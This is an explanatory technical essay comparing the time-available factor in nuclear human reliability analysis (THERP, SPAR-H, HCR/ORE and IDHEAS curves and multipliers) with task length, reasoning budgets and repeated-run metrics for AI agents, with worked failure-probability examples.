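# Task length and reasoning budget in AI agents, compared with the time-available factor in human reliability analysis

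## What a failure probability is, and three meanings of time

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a way of estimating how likely people are to fail at tasks that affect a system's safety. Engineers developed it largely for nuclear power stations, and they treat the time operators have, relative to the time they need, as one of the main influences on failure. AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools. They show patterns that look similar, failing more often on longer tasks and usually succeeding more often when they can reason for longer or try more times. A risk analyst who needs a failure probability for an AI agent might therefore hope to borrow from HRA. Whether that works depends first on what "failure probability" and "time" mean in each field.

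Suppose an alarm sounds in the control room of a nuclear plant. Several instruments disagree, and the crew has 20 minutes to diagnose the fault. A typical crew would need about 12 minutes. This crew takes 15 and diagnoses the fault correctly.

Suppose an operator asks an AI agent to repair a bug in a large program and allows it 200,000 tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes as a unit, so the limit caps how much the agent can reason and do. A skilled programmer would need about two hours for the repair. The agent submits its work after 60,000 tokens, and the repair is wrong. It had most of its allowance left, and more tokens might or might not have helped.

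### Failure on demand

HRA supplies a number for a larger calculation called a probabilistic risk assessment, which analysts use to estimate what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. They build a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event such as the loss of cooling back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They stop at "basic events", which the data don't let them divide further, and give each one a probability. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, distinguishes two forms of that probability in its 2013 glossary of risk terms. The first, the per-demand failure probability, is the chance that a component fails when it is called on. The second is the chance that it fails to keep running for as long as the job lasts. A pump, for example, can fail to start, or it can start and then stop after six hours.

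Human failures are also basic events in the tree. The human error probability (HEP) is the probability that a person or crew fails a defined task on one occasion. Suppose that a certain fault occurs once in 50 years, that the automatic protection fails on one demand in 100, and that the crew, which must then step in, fails one time in 20. If the two failures are independent, the accident frequency is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 per year, or once in 100,000 years. Only the first of these three numbers is a frequency, measured per year, and the other two are probabilities. Doubling the HEP doubles the accident frequency.

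If an AI agent took the crew's place, an analyst would likewise need the probability that it fails this task on one occasion, in the conditions at the plant when it is needed. An average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, does not give this probability, because nobody chose the test tasks to match the tasks that will arise at the plant. The NRC glossary also excludes malevolent behaviour from its definition of human error, so an HEP does not cover sabotage, and an equivalent figure for an AI agent would not cover it either.

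### Baselines and the factors that shift them

Few plants have records of crews failing at a particular task under particular conditions, so analysts often start from a baseline error probability and adjust it. A performance-shaping factor is a condition, such as stress, training or time, that raises or lowers the error probability. Its multiplier is the number the baseline is multiplied by.

*The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces the sources of the numbers in SPAR-H, a widely used method. SPAR-H's baseline failure probability is 0.01 for diagnosis, meaning any cognitive work, and 0.001 for simple actions such as operating a switch. The diagnosis figure comes from an older handbook's estimate for a control-room diagnosis within 30 minutes, so it already reflects a time limit before any adjustment for time. The 20 minutes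 allowed in the example above corresponds to the level SPAR-H labels "barely adequate".

In the 1995 version of the method, poor training multiplied the error probability of an inexperienced crew by 10, and poor ergonomics in an old plant multiplied it by 5. Together, these conditions raise the error probability of a diagnosis from 0.01 to 0.5. Missing procedures add another multiplier of 10, which brings the result to 5, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the effects of the real factors may not multiply and that the factors may not act independently of one another.

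A later method, which the NRC published in 2022 under the name IDHEAS-ECA, combines most factors by addition. It works out a base probability from three conditions (the available information, the crew's familiarity with the situation and the complexity of the task) and scales it by

1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …

where each weight w is the ratio of the error rate with the adverse condition to the error rate without it. Weights of 10 and 5 then give a scaling of 14, where multiplication gives 50. On a base of 0.01 the two rules yield 0.14 and 0.5. The choice of rule matters as much here as most of the factors do, and it would matter in the same way for anyone who assembled an error probability for an AI agent from separate adjustments.

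### Time required, time available, time used

The word "time" covers three quantities in both stories.

| | Control-room crew | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 20 minutes | 200,000 tokens |
| Time required | about 12 minutes for a typical crew | about two hours for a skilled programmer, as a stand-in |
| Time used | 15 minutes | 60,000 tokens |

Time available is how long the performer has before the action is too late. In IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst calculates it by taking the total time the plant's physics allows and subtracting the delay before the crew receives and acknowledges a cue. Time required is how long the performer needs, which the analyst calculates by adding up the time for noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. Crews differ, so time required is a distribution. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024) gives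 guidance on using data and expert judgement to estimate both quantities as distributions.

*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains that the method's time factor concerns the time available relative to the time required, and suggests looking at the margin between the two. It also has the analyst subtract the time needed for the physical action first and treat the remainder as the time available for diagnosis. For example, a crew with 25 minutes available and five minutes of valve work has 20 minutes for diagnosis.

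The NRC turns the comparison into a probability. It writes P_t for the chance that the time required exceeds the time available, and P_c for the chance that the crew goes wrong even though it has enough time. The overall error probability is

HEP = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

One of its examples is the use of a portable generator, which half of the crews complete within 30 minutes and 95% within 40. The NRC recommends modeling the time required with a lognormal curve, which is skewed, with a long tail of slow crews. A lognormal curve through those two points implies that 19% of crews would be late if they had 35 minutes, 1% if they had 45, and about four in 100,000 if they had an hour. The last figure deserves little trust because it comes from the far tail of a curve fitted to only two points. The 1% figure is also sensitive to the assumption that crews have exactly 45 minutes. If the time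 available is uncertain, with a 90% chance of lying between about 35 and 58 minutes, the probability of being late rises to roughly 4%. The NRC warns that using a single fixed value for the time available makes P_t too low.

P_t assumes that the crew works at its normal pace, and any extra mistakes from hurrying under felt time pressure count towards P_c.

Time used is the time the performer spent on one attempt. It is the easiest of the three to record but also the easiest to misread, because hard problems tend to take longer. Failed runs may therefore be longer than successful ones even where allowing more time would only have helped. To measure the effect of the time allowed, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the task the same.

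HRA curves hold the task fixed and vary the time available. The best-known curves for AI agents, from the evaluation organisation METR, instead vary the length of the task, measured in human time (how long a skilled person takes to do it), and give the agent a generous budget. Task length is therefore the closer analogue of time required, and reasoning budget, the computation a model may spend on a task at run time, is the closer analogue of time available.

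The second half of that analogy is looser than the first. Human time describes a person's effort, and an agent may need only seconds for a task that takes a programmer an hour, or never manage one that takes a minute. Longer tasks in a test set are also usually more complex, so a curve of success against task length cannot separate the effect of length from that of complexity. In human reliability analysis, Whaley and colleagues caution against counting one influence twice, as when a complex action takes longer and the analyst penalizes it for both complexity and shortage of time.

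Under the NRC's split, an agent that reaches its token limit in the middle of a repair fails under P_t. The agent in the example stopped with 140,000 tokens to spare, so its failure falls under P_c, as do most failures on long tasks when the budget is generous. A falling curve of success against task length is therefore mainly evidence about errors made with enough time, and an analyst can learn little from it about the effect of a tighter budget.

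### Steps and repeated runs

An agent works in steps. In each step, the model writes some text, usually ending in an action such as running a command, and receives the result. The simplest account of long tasks, the per-step rate model, assumes that every step fails independently with the same probability. If p is the chance that a step succeeds, the chance that all N steps succeed is p^N. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is about 37%.

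Researchers can also run an agent on the same task again and again, which is hardly possible with a crew, since people remember. Two measures summarise such runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task on which each run succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With p = 0.7 and five runs, pass@5 is 99.8% and pass^5 is 17%. These formulas apply to each task separately and may not hold for a success rate averaged over tasks. If an agent always solves 70% of the tasks in a test set and never solves the rest, its average success rate is also 0.7, but pass@5 and pass^5 are both 70%, because repeating a task never changes the result.

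For one demand on one agent, the failure probability is one minus the success rate of a single run. Pass@k is relevant only if something can recognise a successful run among the k. The close counterpart in HRA is recovery, the chance that a crew notices and corrects its own error. The NRC lets analysts credit recovery when the crew can still return to the point of failure, cues reveal the error, someone is assigned to watch for them, and the cues come early enough to act on. It adds that truly independent opportunities to correct an error do not exist. An analyst who wanted to use a pass@k figure in a risk model would have to meet much the same conditions, and five runs of one model on one misleading problem are unlikely to be independent.

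### Survival functions and hazard rates

Statisticians describe curves like these with a survival function and a hazard rate. Let T be the time at which an event happens. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that it happens in the next short interval, given that it has not happened yet.

Suppose 1,000 runs of a long task start together and 100 of them fail in the first hour. If 90 of the remaining 900 fail in the second hour and 81 of the remaining 810 in the third, the hazard is a constant 10% an hour, and the survival function is 0.90, 0.81, 0.73. The number of failures falls each hour only because fewer runs are left. If instead only 45 of the 900 fail in the second hour, the hazard has dropped to 5%. Machines can show both patterns, and their hazard can also rise. In the "bathtub curve"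 in the NRC glossary, the failure rate falls while defective parts drop out, stays level in the middle of a component's life, and rises towards the end.

Three formulas cover most of the curves in this field.

- Exponential: S(t) = e^(−λt). The hazard is constant and equal to λ. This is the per-step rate model in continuous time.
- Weibull: S(t) = e^(−(λt)^κ). The shape κ makes the hazard fall when it is below 1 and rise when it is above 1. At κ = 1 the curve is exponential.
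- Log-logistic: S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here h is the median and β the slope. The hazard falls throughout if β is 1 or less, and otherwise rises first and falls later. A slope fitted against logarithms to base 2 has to be divided by 0.693 before it goes into this formula.

The two fields use the same mathematics, but "survival" has opposite meanings in them. On a crew's curve the event is the correct response, so survival means that the crew has still not responded, and a high value is bad. On an agent's curve the event is failure, so survival means success. METR's curve combines different tasks of different lengths, and each point reflects whole runs rather than a moment within one run. Reading its shape as the hazard within a task therefore requires an extra assumption, so the Weibull shape needs two symbols: κ for a curve fitted across tasks and κ_w for the shape within one task.

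The three curves can match in the middle but differ at the ends. Each curve below has a median of one hour, so an agent that follows it fails half of the one-hour tasks.

| Task length | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 0.7% fail | 4.3% fail | 1.0% fail |
| 6 minutes | 6.7% fail | 16% fail | 9.1% fail |
| 1 hour | 50% fail | 50% fail | 50% fail |
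| 4 hours | 94% fail | 80% fail | 80% fail |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves are indistinguishable at four hours but differ by a factor of four at 36 seconds. Risk analysts usually need failure probabilities at that low end, where an ordinary-sized test set would produce almost no failures.

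## Nuclear curves of failure probability against time

Nuclear analysts also need probabilities from the low end of a curve and have few failures to observe. Their main tool is the time-reliability curve, which plots the probability that a crew has not yet responded correctly against the time available. Three of these curves have shaped the field. The first came from expert consensus in the early 1980s, the second from a theory of human behaviour, and the third from data on crews in training simulators.

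### The THERP diagnosis curve

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published the first curve in 1983, in their handbook for the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The curve gives the probability that a control-room team has failed to diagnose an abnormal event within a given time after the alarms. The handbook includes two versions of the curve. Analysts use the cautious version for screening, a first pass that picks out the human failures worth studying, and the nominal version for more detailed analysis.

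| Time since the alarms | Screening value | Nominal value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 hour | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 day | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

SPAR-H's baseline of 0.01 for diagnosis is the handbook's screening value at 30 minutes. The handbook's nominal value at that time is 0.001, with an uncertainty factor of 10 in each direction, so the plausible range is 0.0001 to 0.01.

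If a second abnormal event occurs close to the first, the analyst shifts the curve ten minutes later. The crew then has a 0.01 chance of not having diagnosed the second event after 30 minutes, the same as for a single event after 20 minutes.

The curve is roughly lognormal. A lognormal through the nominal values at 10 and 20 minutes has a median of 4.3 minutes and gives 0.0017 at 30 minutes, close to the handbook's 0.001. At one hour it gives 0.00003, a third of the handbook's value, and at one day it gives practically zero, while the handbook gives 0.00001. The long flat tail therefore reflects a separate judgement that some crews will fail however long they have.

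None of these values are based on measurements. *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches* (Boring, Shirley and colleagues, 2014) traces them to expert consensus and repeats an earlier verdict that they are "highly speculative". The curve also accounts for almost nothing except the time available. The crew in the earlier example had 20 minutes for a diagnosis that typically takes 12, and the nominal curve gives a failure probability of 1%. The probability would still be 1% if the diagnosis typically took only two minutes.

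### The Human Cognitive Reliability model

In 1984 G. W. Hannaman, A. J. Spurgin and Y. D. Lukic proposed a model that corrects this. They worked for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US power industry, and called their model Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR). It measures time in multiples of T½, the median time that crews need for the task. The probability that a crew has not responded by time t is

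P(t) = exp{ −[ ((t / T½) − C₁) / C₂ ]^c }.

This is a Weibull curve with a delayed start. C₁ is the shortest time in which any crew responds, as a fraction of the median response time. C₂ stretches the curve, and c sets its shape.

The three constants depend on the kind of thinking the task requires. The model takes its categories from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied human error. Su, Gao and colleagues (2022) describe them in *Handling Uncertainty in Human Cognitive Reliability Method for Safety Assessment*. Skill-based behaviour is an immediate, practised response to a familiar signal. In rule-based behaviour, operators choose a procedure and follow it. In knowledge-based behaviour, the situation is new and no procedure fits, so operators must reason from what they know.

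| Behaviour | C₁ | C₂ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 |
| Rule-based | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 |

Each row gives a probability of one half when t equals T½, as it must if T½ is the median. The rows differ in how fast the curve falls after that. The hazard rate, which here is the rate at which the remaining crews respond, rises with time when c = 1.2 and falls when c = 0.8. In the second case, the longer a crew has been working on an unfamiliar fault, the less likely it is to solve it in the next minute. Researchers have since fitted Weibull curves to AI agents, with failure rather than response as the event.

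Experience, stress and the quality of the instruments enter through the median:

T½ = T½,nominal × (1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)(1 + K₃).

Kancev and Hausherr (2025), in *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, list the values of K₁, K₂ and K₃. K₁ is −0.22 for advanced operators, 0 for good ones and 0.44 for those with insufficient experience. K₂ is 0 in normal conditions, 0.28 in a potential emergency and 0.44 in a serious one. K₃ runs from −0.22 for an excellent interface to 0.92 for an extremely poor one. The worst combination makes the median response time four times as long. These factors act on the crew's response time, whereas a SPAR-H multiplier acts on the error probability directly. The same K therefore changes the probability a lot in some tasks and only a little in others, depending on how much time there is to spare.

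In one published example, a reactor's automatic emergency shutdown has failed, and the operators must insert the control rods themselves, which is called a manual scram. The calculation has four steps.

1. The nominal median is 25 seconds, 10 to detect the failure and 15 to act. The example gives no source for these times.
2. The operators are well trained and the interface is good, so K₁ and K₃ are 0. The situation is a potential emergency, so K₂ is 0.28 and the median becomes 32 seconds.
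3. An engineering study by the reactor's manufacturer, Westinghouse, put the time available at 79 seconds, or 2.47 medians.
4. The analyst classes the response as skill-based. The formula gives exp{−[(2.47 − 0.7) / 0.407]^1.2}, which is 0.0029.

This result is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Without the stress correction, the probability is 0.00017, so the seven seconds that the correction adds to the median make failure 17 times as likely. The choice of behaviour type matters even more. For the same crew and the same 79 seconds, the probability is 6% if the analyst decides that the operators are following a rule, and 13% if the analyst decides that they have to reason out what to do. These are 21 and 43 times the skill-based figure.

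Su and colleagues point out that no clear boundary separates the three types and that analysts assign them by opinion. In their version of the scram case, they pooled several analysts' judgements, which came out at roughly 86% skill-based and 14% rule-based, and blended the constants in those proportions. With the constants in the table and a median of 32 seconds, this blend gives a failure probability of about 0.6%, twice the original answer. Blending avoids an abrupt jump between categories, but only observations of crews could show whether the categories describe how crews behave.

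### The Operator Reliability Experiments

EPRI made those observations in the 1980s, during a project called the Operator Reliability Experiments (ORE). In *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology. Part II*, Moieni, Spurgin and Singh (1994) recall the need to check the HCR model's validity during the project. According to Boring and colleagues, ORE covered eight plants, four with pressurized-water reactors and four with boiling-water reactors. The researchers watched several crews at each plant, in 14 scenarios for pressurized-water reactors and 16 for boiling-water reactors.

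To draw a curve from such sessions, the researchers sorted the crews' response times for one action and plotted the share of crews that had not yet responded. With ten crews, the curve drops by 10 percentage points each time a crew responds. The lowest observable value above zero is therefore 10%, and every smaller probability comes from the formula fitted to the points.

The crews' times did not support the three behaviour types. The revised method, which analysts call HCR/ORE, replaces them with categories that depend on how the cue relates to the action, something an analyst can establish from the scenario and the procedures. It also replaces the Weibull curve with a lognormal one:

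P(no response in time) = 1 − Φ( ln(T_available / T½) / σ ).

Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the response times, which measures how much crews differ. The formula gives the NRC's P_t when the time required is lognormal and the time available is fixed. Boring and colleagues give the average σ for three categories, each with an approximate range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

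| When the crew must respond | Pressurized-water reactors | Boiling-water reactors |
|---|---|---|
| After an alarm or reading shows that the plant's state has changed | 0.57 (0.26–0.88) | 0.70 (0.40–1.00) |
| Once a reading has passed a set limit | 0.38 (0.07–0.69) | 0.58 (0.20–0.96) |
| Before a reading reaches a critical limit | 0.77 (too few data for a range) | 0.75 (0.59–0.91) |

The ranges overlap heavily, so the new categories do not separate actions sharply either.

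In one of the actions in the experiments, the crew has to isolate a steam generator after one of its tubes ruptures and leaks radioactive coolant into the steam circuit. The median time for this averaged 500 seconds. If the crew has 1,000 seconds, twice the median, the formula gives a failure probability of 1 − Φ(ln 2/0.38) = 1 − Φ(1.82), or 3.4%, with σ = 0.38. With σ = 0.77, it gives 1 − Φ(0.90), or 18%. About two-thirds of crews would take between 342 and 731 seconds with the smaller σ, and between 232 and 1,080 seconds with the larger one.

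The individual medians behind the average for this action also varied widely, from 220 to 1,021 seconds. With σ = 0.38 and the same 1,000 seconds available, the fastest median implies that three or four crews in 100,000 would be late, and the slowest that just over half would be. An analyst who borrows the 500-second figure for another plant could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Measuring the median at the plant itself would improve the estimate far more than using a better formula.

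Comparing the old and new curves supports this. The table gives the probability of no response for three ratios of time available to median time. The first row is for the crew with 20 minutes for a 12-minute diagnosis.

| Time available ÷ median | HCR, skill | HCR, rule | HCR, knowledge | Lognormal, σ = 0.38 | Lognormal, σ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 6% | 19% | 26% | 9% | 25% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 12% | 19% | 3.4% | 18% |
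| 5 | 4 in 100 million | 0.25% | 1.8% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% |

HCR's knowledge-based curve and the wide lognormal are almost the same over this range. The two steep curves agree within a factor of two when time is short, but at five times the median time they differ by a factor of more than 200. No set of simulator sessions could show which is right at that point. The first row is well above the 1% that THERP's nominal curve gives for 20 minutes, because a 12-minute diagnosis is slow by that curve's standard.

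The scram example can be checked the same way. In the experiments, crews at pressurized-water reactors took a median of 16 seconds to trip the reactor by hand, half the 32 seconds in the HCR calculation. If the action belongs in the table's first category, with σ = 0.57, the chance of missing the 79-second limit is 0.26%. This is very near HCR's 0.29% only because the crews were faster than the example assumed and their times varied more than the skill-based curve allows, two differences that cancel. With σ at 0.88, the upper end of its range, the chance would be 3.5%.

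The NRC's portable generator example implies a σ of about 0.17, less than half the smallest average in the experiments. Connecting a generator is physical work, and crews' times may well vary less for it than for diagnosis. But if σ were 0.38, 14% of crews would take longer than the 45 minutes available, instead of 1%.

σ is easy to mistake for a measure of difficulty. Kohlhepp (2005), in *Evaluation of the Use of Engineering Judgments Applied to Analytical Human Reliability*, describes how EPRI's software for these analyses, the HRA Calculator, selects a σ from the quality of the procedures, the crew's training and the level of stress. Worse conditions generally mean a larger σ, and this raises the failure probability as long as the crew has more time than the median. When it has less, the effect reverses. With a median of 500 seconds and only 400 available, the probability of failure is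 72% at σ = 0.38 and 61% at σ = 0.77, because a wider spread includes more unusually fast crews. An analyst who makes conditions worse in such a case, without also lengthening the median, will find that the crew appears to improve.

### Responding in time, but wrongly

These formulas give the probability that a crew has not responded by a deadline. A crew can also respond in time but do the wrong thing, such as diagnosing the wrong fault or diagnosing the right one and then turning the wrong valve.

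The HRA Calculator treats the valve separately. Kohlhepp explains that the analyst first subtracts the time for the physical action, as in SPAR-H, and enters the remaining time into the lognormal formula. For execution errors, the analyst lists each critical step, takes its probabilities of omission and of a wrong action from THERP's tables, and multiplies them by up to 5 for stress. The software combines the result with the probability of no response, since either failure would fail the task.

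This calculation does not account for wrong diagnoses. Kancev and Hausherr note that HCR/ORE does not explicitly address errors of commission, in which the crew does something harmful instead of failing to act. They add that in practice it assumes a diagnosis will not fail if there is enough time. The scram example also leaves out misdiagnosis, because the chance of it was judged to be minimal.

That assumption can be badly wrong. Moieni and colleagues report that 14 or 15 crews failed in the simulator because of a mistake in one plant's written procedure for restoring the main water supply to the steam generators. Extra time would not have helped, because the crews needed a correct procedure. The plant's owner corrected the procedure and reviewed the reasoning behind it.

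The effect on a risk estimate is largest when time is plentiful. For illustration, suppose the steam-generator crew (σ = 0.38) has a 2% chance of a wrong diagnosis that it never corrects and a 1% chance of an execution error. With 1,000 seconds available, the total failure probability is 6.3%, and slow response accounts for about half of it. With an hour available, the chance of no response falls to one in ten million, but the total is still 3%, and more time would not lower it further.

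EPRI also offers eight decision trees for the missing part, one for each way a crew can go wrong. Four cover problems with information, which may be unavailable, overlooked, misread or misleading. The other four cover problems with procedures, where a crew may skip a step, misinterpret an instruction, make a mistake in the logic or deliberately break a rule. Kohlhepp describes the trees and the lognormal formula as alternatives for estimating the cognitive part of the error. Under the NRC's split they cover different failures, since the trees mostly describe P_c and the formula describes P_t. An analyst who uses only the formula therefore leaves out most of P_c, though not execution errors.

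The omission would be more serious for an AI agent, because a non-response curve based only on submission times would count the failed bug repair in the earlier example as a success.

### Newer data and continued use

After forty years, analysts still widely use the expert curve for diagnosis errors, as Jung, Kim and Park (2024) note in *A time-reliability correlation for estimating the diagnosis error probability*, and Korea's standard method for nuclear risk studies relies on it. They developed a new curve for plants with modern control-room interfaces, using simulator data instead of expert opinion. Jung (2024), in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, also used simulator records to examine how long crews take to make a diagnosis and what kinds of errors they make. Studying both matters because response times alone do not show whether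 a quick diagnosis was wrong.

New data will not produce one curve for every plant. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2024) draws on experiments by Japanese utilities and reactor vendors and reports that response times vary tenfold between crews. Results also depended on the scenario and differed between American and Japanese crews. In its 2006 review of HRA methods, the NRC had similarly objected that THERP applies a single curve to all conditions with only a few factors to adjust it, so analysts have to make their scenario fit the curve.

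Kancev and Hausherr measured how much the choice of curve changes a plant's estimated risk. They work at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland, which was building a new risk model with THERP as its preferred method. They calculated the diagnosis part of 25 operator actions from that model twice, first with THERP's curve and then with HCR/ORE, and left the execution part unchanged. The plant's estimated core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core, was about 33% lower with HCR/ORE.

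The failure probabilities of individual actions changed much more than the total, and in both directions. One rose from 0.0045 to 0.053, almost twelvefold, and another rose from 0.047 to 0.32. A third fell from 0.014 to 0.0034. The total went down because the actions whose probabilities fell accounted for more of the plant's risk than those whose probabilities rose. The estimate for a plant with a different mix of actions could have risen, so the 33% drop does not show that one curve is generally more cautious than the other.

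The inputs to the comparison were also rough. Most of the nominal medians were round figures such as 2, 5 or 10 minutes. Kancev and Hausherr adjusted them with the 1984 factors for experience, stress and interface, and took σ from the later experiments. They also set a minimum of 0.0001 for THERP's diagnosis probability. On the lower THERP curve, which they applied to easier diagnoses, the probability reaches that minimum after 40 minutes and stays there.

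They chose σ by cue category, although the software they used still lets an analyst choose it by skill-, rule- or knowledge-based behaviour. Outsiders cannot easily judge between the two options, because EPRI has never published the simulator data behind the curves.

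## The SPAR-H time multiplier, and what it would mean for an AI model

SPAR-H uses five levels of available time instead of a curve. The analyst compares the time available with the time required, picks a level, and multiplies the baseline error probability by the number assigned to that level. The method's 2005 manual, NUREG/CR-6883, defines the levels on its worksheets, with different wording for diagnosis and action.

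| Level | Time available for a diagnosis | Time available for an action | Multiplier | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | too short, whatever the crew does | too short, whatever the crew does | none | 1 | 1 |
| Barely adequate | about two-thirds of the average time required | about equal to the time required | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Nominal | enough on average | slightly more than the minimum | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
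| Extra | one to two times nominal, and over 30 minutes | at least 5 times the time required | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Expansive | over twice nominal, and over 30 minutes | at least 50 times the time required | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

The last two columns give the failure probability when every other factor is normal. If time is inadequate, the analyst sets the probability to 1 regardless of the other factors. For a reactor that is shut down or at low power, the worksheet gives a multiplier of 0.1 to 0.01 for expansive diagnosis time, with the low end used for cases such as a long planned outage.

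The 2011 guidance from Whaley and colleagues restates the levels in terms of the time margin, which is the time available minus the time required. Time is inadequate if the margin is negative, barely adequate if it is zero, nominal if it is small, extra if it is larger, and expansive if it exceeds the time required. The guidance presents this as another way to reach the same levels, but the two methods can give different results. Suppose a crew has ten minutes for four minutes of valve work. On the worksheet, the time is nominal because ten minutes is less than five times the four required, so the failure probability is 0.001. Under the margin rule, the time is expansive because the six-minute margin exceeds the time required, so the probability is 0.00001.

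The crew with 20 minutes for a 12-minute diagnosis could receive three different ratings. SPAR-H's "barely adequate" value comes from THERP's entry for 20 minutes, so a rating based on that entry would be "barely adequate", with an error probability of 0.1. On the worksheet, the ratio of available to required time is 1.67, which would count as extra time only if the crew had more than 30 minutes, so the rating is nominal and the probability is 0.01. If the rating is based on the margin, the eight spare minutes are fewer than the 12 required, so the crew has extra time and the probability is 0.001.

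### One diagnosis at every level

A slower diagnosis can pass through all five levels without this ambiguity about the 30-minute condition. Suppose crews need 24 minutes on average. The last column below gives the share of crews that would still be working when time ran out, according to the lognormal formula with a median of 24 minutes and σ = 0.38.

| Time available | Ratio | Margin | SPAR-H level | SPAR-H failure probability | Crews still working |
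|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.21 | −19 minutes | Inadequate | 1 | nearly 100% |
| 16 minutes | 0.67 | −8 minutes | Barely adequate | 0.1 | 86% |
| 28 minutes | 1.17 | 4 minutes | Nominal | 0.01 | 34% |
| 40 minutes | 1.67 | 16 minutes | Extra | 0.001 | 9% |
| 60 minutes | 2.5 | 36 minutes | Expansive | 0.0001 | 0.8% |

SPAR-H gives far lower failure probabilities than the lognormal formula at every level except the first, even though its figure is supposed to include wrong diagnoses as well as late ones. The gap comes mostly from the meaning of "time required". For only 1% of these crews to be late, they would need 58 minutes, or 2.4 times the median. For 28 minutes to be enough for 99% of them, σ would have to be about 0.07, far below any average from the simulator experiments. The nominal level therefore fits those data only if the analyst takes the time required from the slow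 end of the distribution.

In their guidance, Whaley and colleagues instead suggest estimating the time a better-than-average operator needs and adding a small but significant margin. This resolves the problem in the 16-minute row, where the average crew has a negative margin and the margin rule would otherwise make failure certain. If a fast crew needs 16 minutes, its margin is zero and the level is barely adequate.

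SPAR-H's estimated probability also changes sharply at the boundaries between time categories. It is 0.01 with 29 minutes available, 0.001 with 31 minutes, and 0.0001 with 49 minutes. The estimate therefore falls by a factor of 100 over 20 minutes, while the lognormal figure falls by a factor of ten. Because of these jumps, Whaley and colleagues warn analysts against relying on precise time estimates. They also bar any reduction below the baseline when the analyst has divided the time between diagnosis and action without estimating how long the diagnosis takes.

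### Where the multipliers come from

In the 1995 version of SPAR-H, time shared a single factor with complexity, stress and workload, and a calm crew with plenty of time got no reduction in its error probability. The 1999 revision gave time its own factor. Boring and Blackman match its five levels to the entries for one minute, 20 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and one day in THERP's diagnosis table, whose probabilities are screening values. The 30-minute entry sets the nominal level because of a general rule about how long operators should have before they must act.

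THERP's table lists error probabilities by minutes since the alarm, while SPAR-H applies the same numbers to a ratio. For the crew with 60 minutes for a 24-minute diagnosis, SPAR-H gives an error probability of 0.0001. THERP gives that value only for a full day, and its value for one hour is ten times higher. The SPAR-H manual's wording is unclear. Its definition of expansive time, reproduced in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors* (Laumann and Rasmussen, 2014), requires more than twice the nominal time but also mentions "a day or more".

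SPAR-H's developers used expert judgment to fill gaps in THERP. Boring and Blackman explain that THERP had no ready way to credit good conditions, so the developers extrapolated the multipliers below 1. Boring and Blackman call the effect of these multipliers negligible, but the two for time divide an error probability by 10 or 100, which is a large effect. Those two do match THERP's entries for one hour and one day. The THERP table covers only diagnosis, so SPAR-H's action column depends on the assumption that time affects diagnosis and action in the same proportion.

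Laumann and Rasmussen interviewed consultants who had used SPAR-H in the petroleum industry. Laumann and Rasmussen object that SPAR-H's developers left out THERP's ten-minute entry, where the probability is 0.5, without giving a reason. They would add a multiplier of 50 for extreme time pressure and drop the multiplier of 0.01, which they consider very optimistic. They also found that SPAR-H's guidelines include little on how to estimate the time required, even though every level depends on it.

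Laumann and Rasmussen also object that SPAR-H counts the feeling of being rushed under its stress factor, although a shortage of time usually causes that feeling. They cite an earlier finding that analysts' ratings of the two factors correlated at 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action. An analyst who rates a rushed crew's time as barely adequate and its stress as extreme multiplies the base error probability of 0.01 by 10 and then by 5, to get 0.5, which may count one problem twice. SPAR-H's five fixed time levels also cannot express uncertainty about time, but the NRC's later IDHEAS method for reactors at power includes a model for it.

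### A unit for an AI model's time required

To rate an AI agent on this scale, an analyst would first need to know the time required for the agent to do the task. METR has measured how long people take on many tasks, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) explains that a time horizon describes the human labor an AI can replace, not the AI's own working time.

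Suppose an agent works four times as fast as a programmer and has 40 minutes for a repair that would take the programmer two hours. The agent needs only 30 minutes, so it has enough time. But if an analyst used the programmer's two hours as the time required, the agent would have only a third of it, and SPAR-H would set its failure probability to 1.

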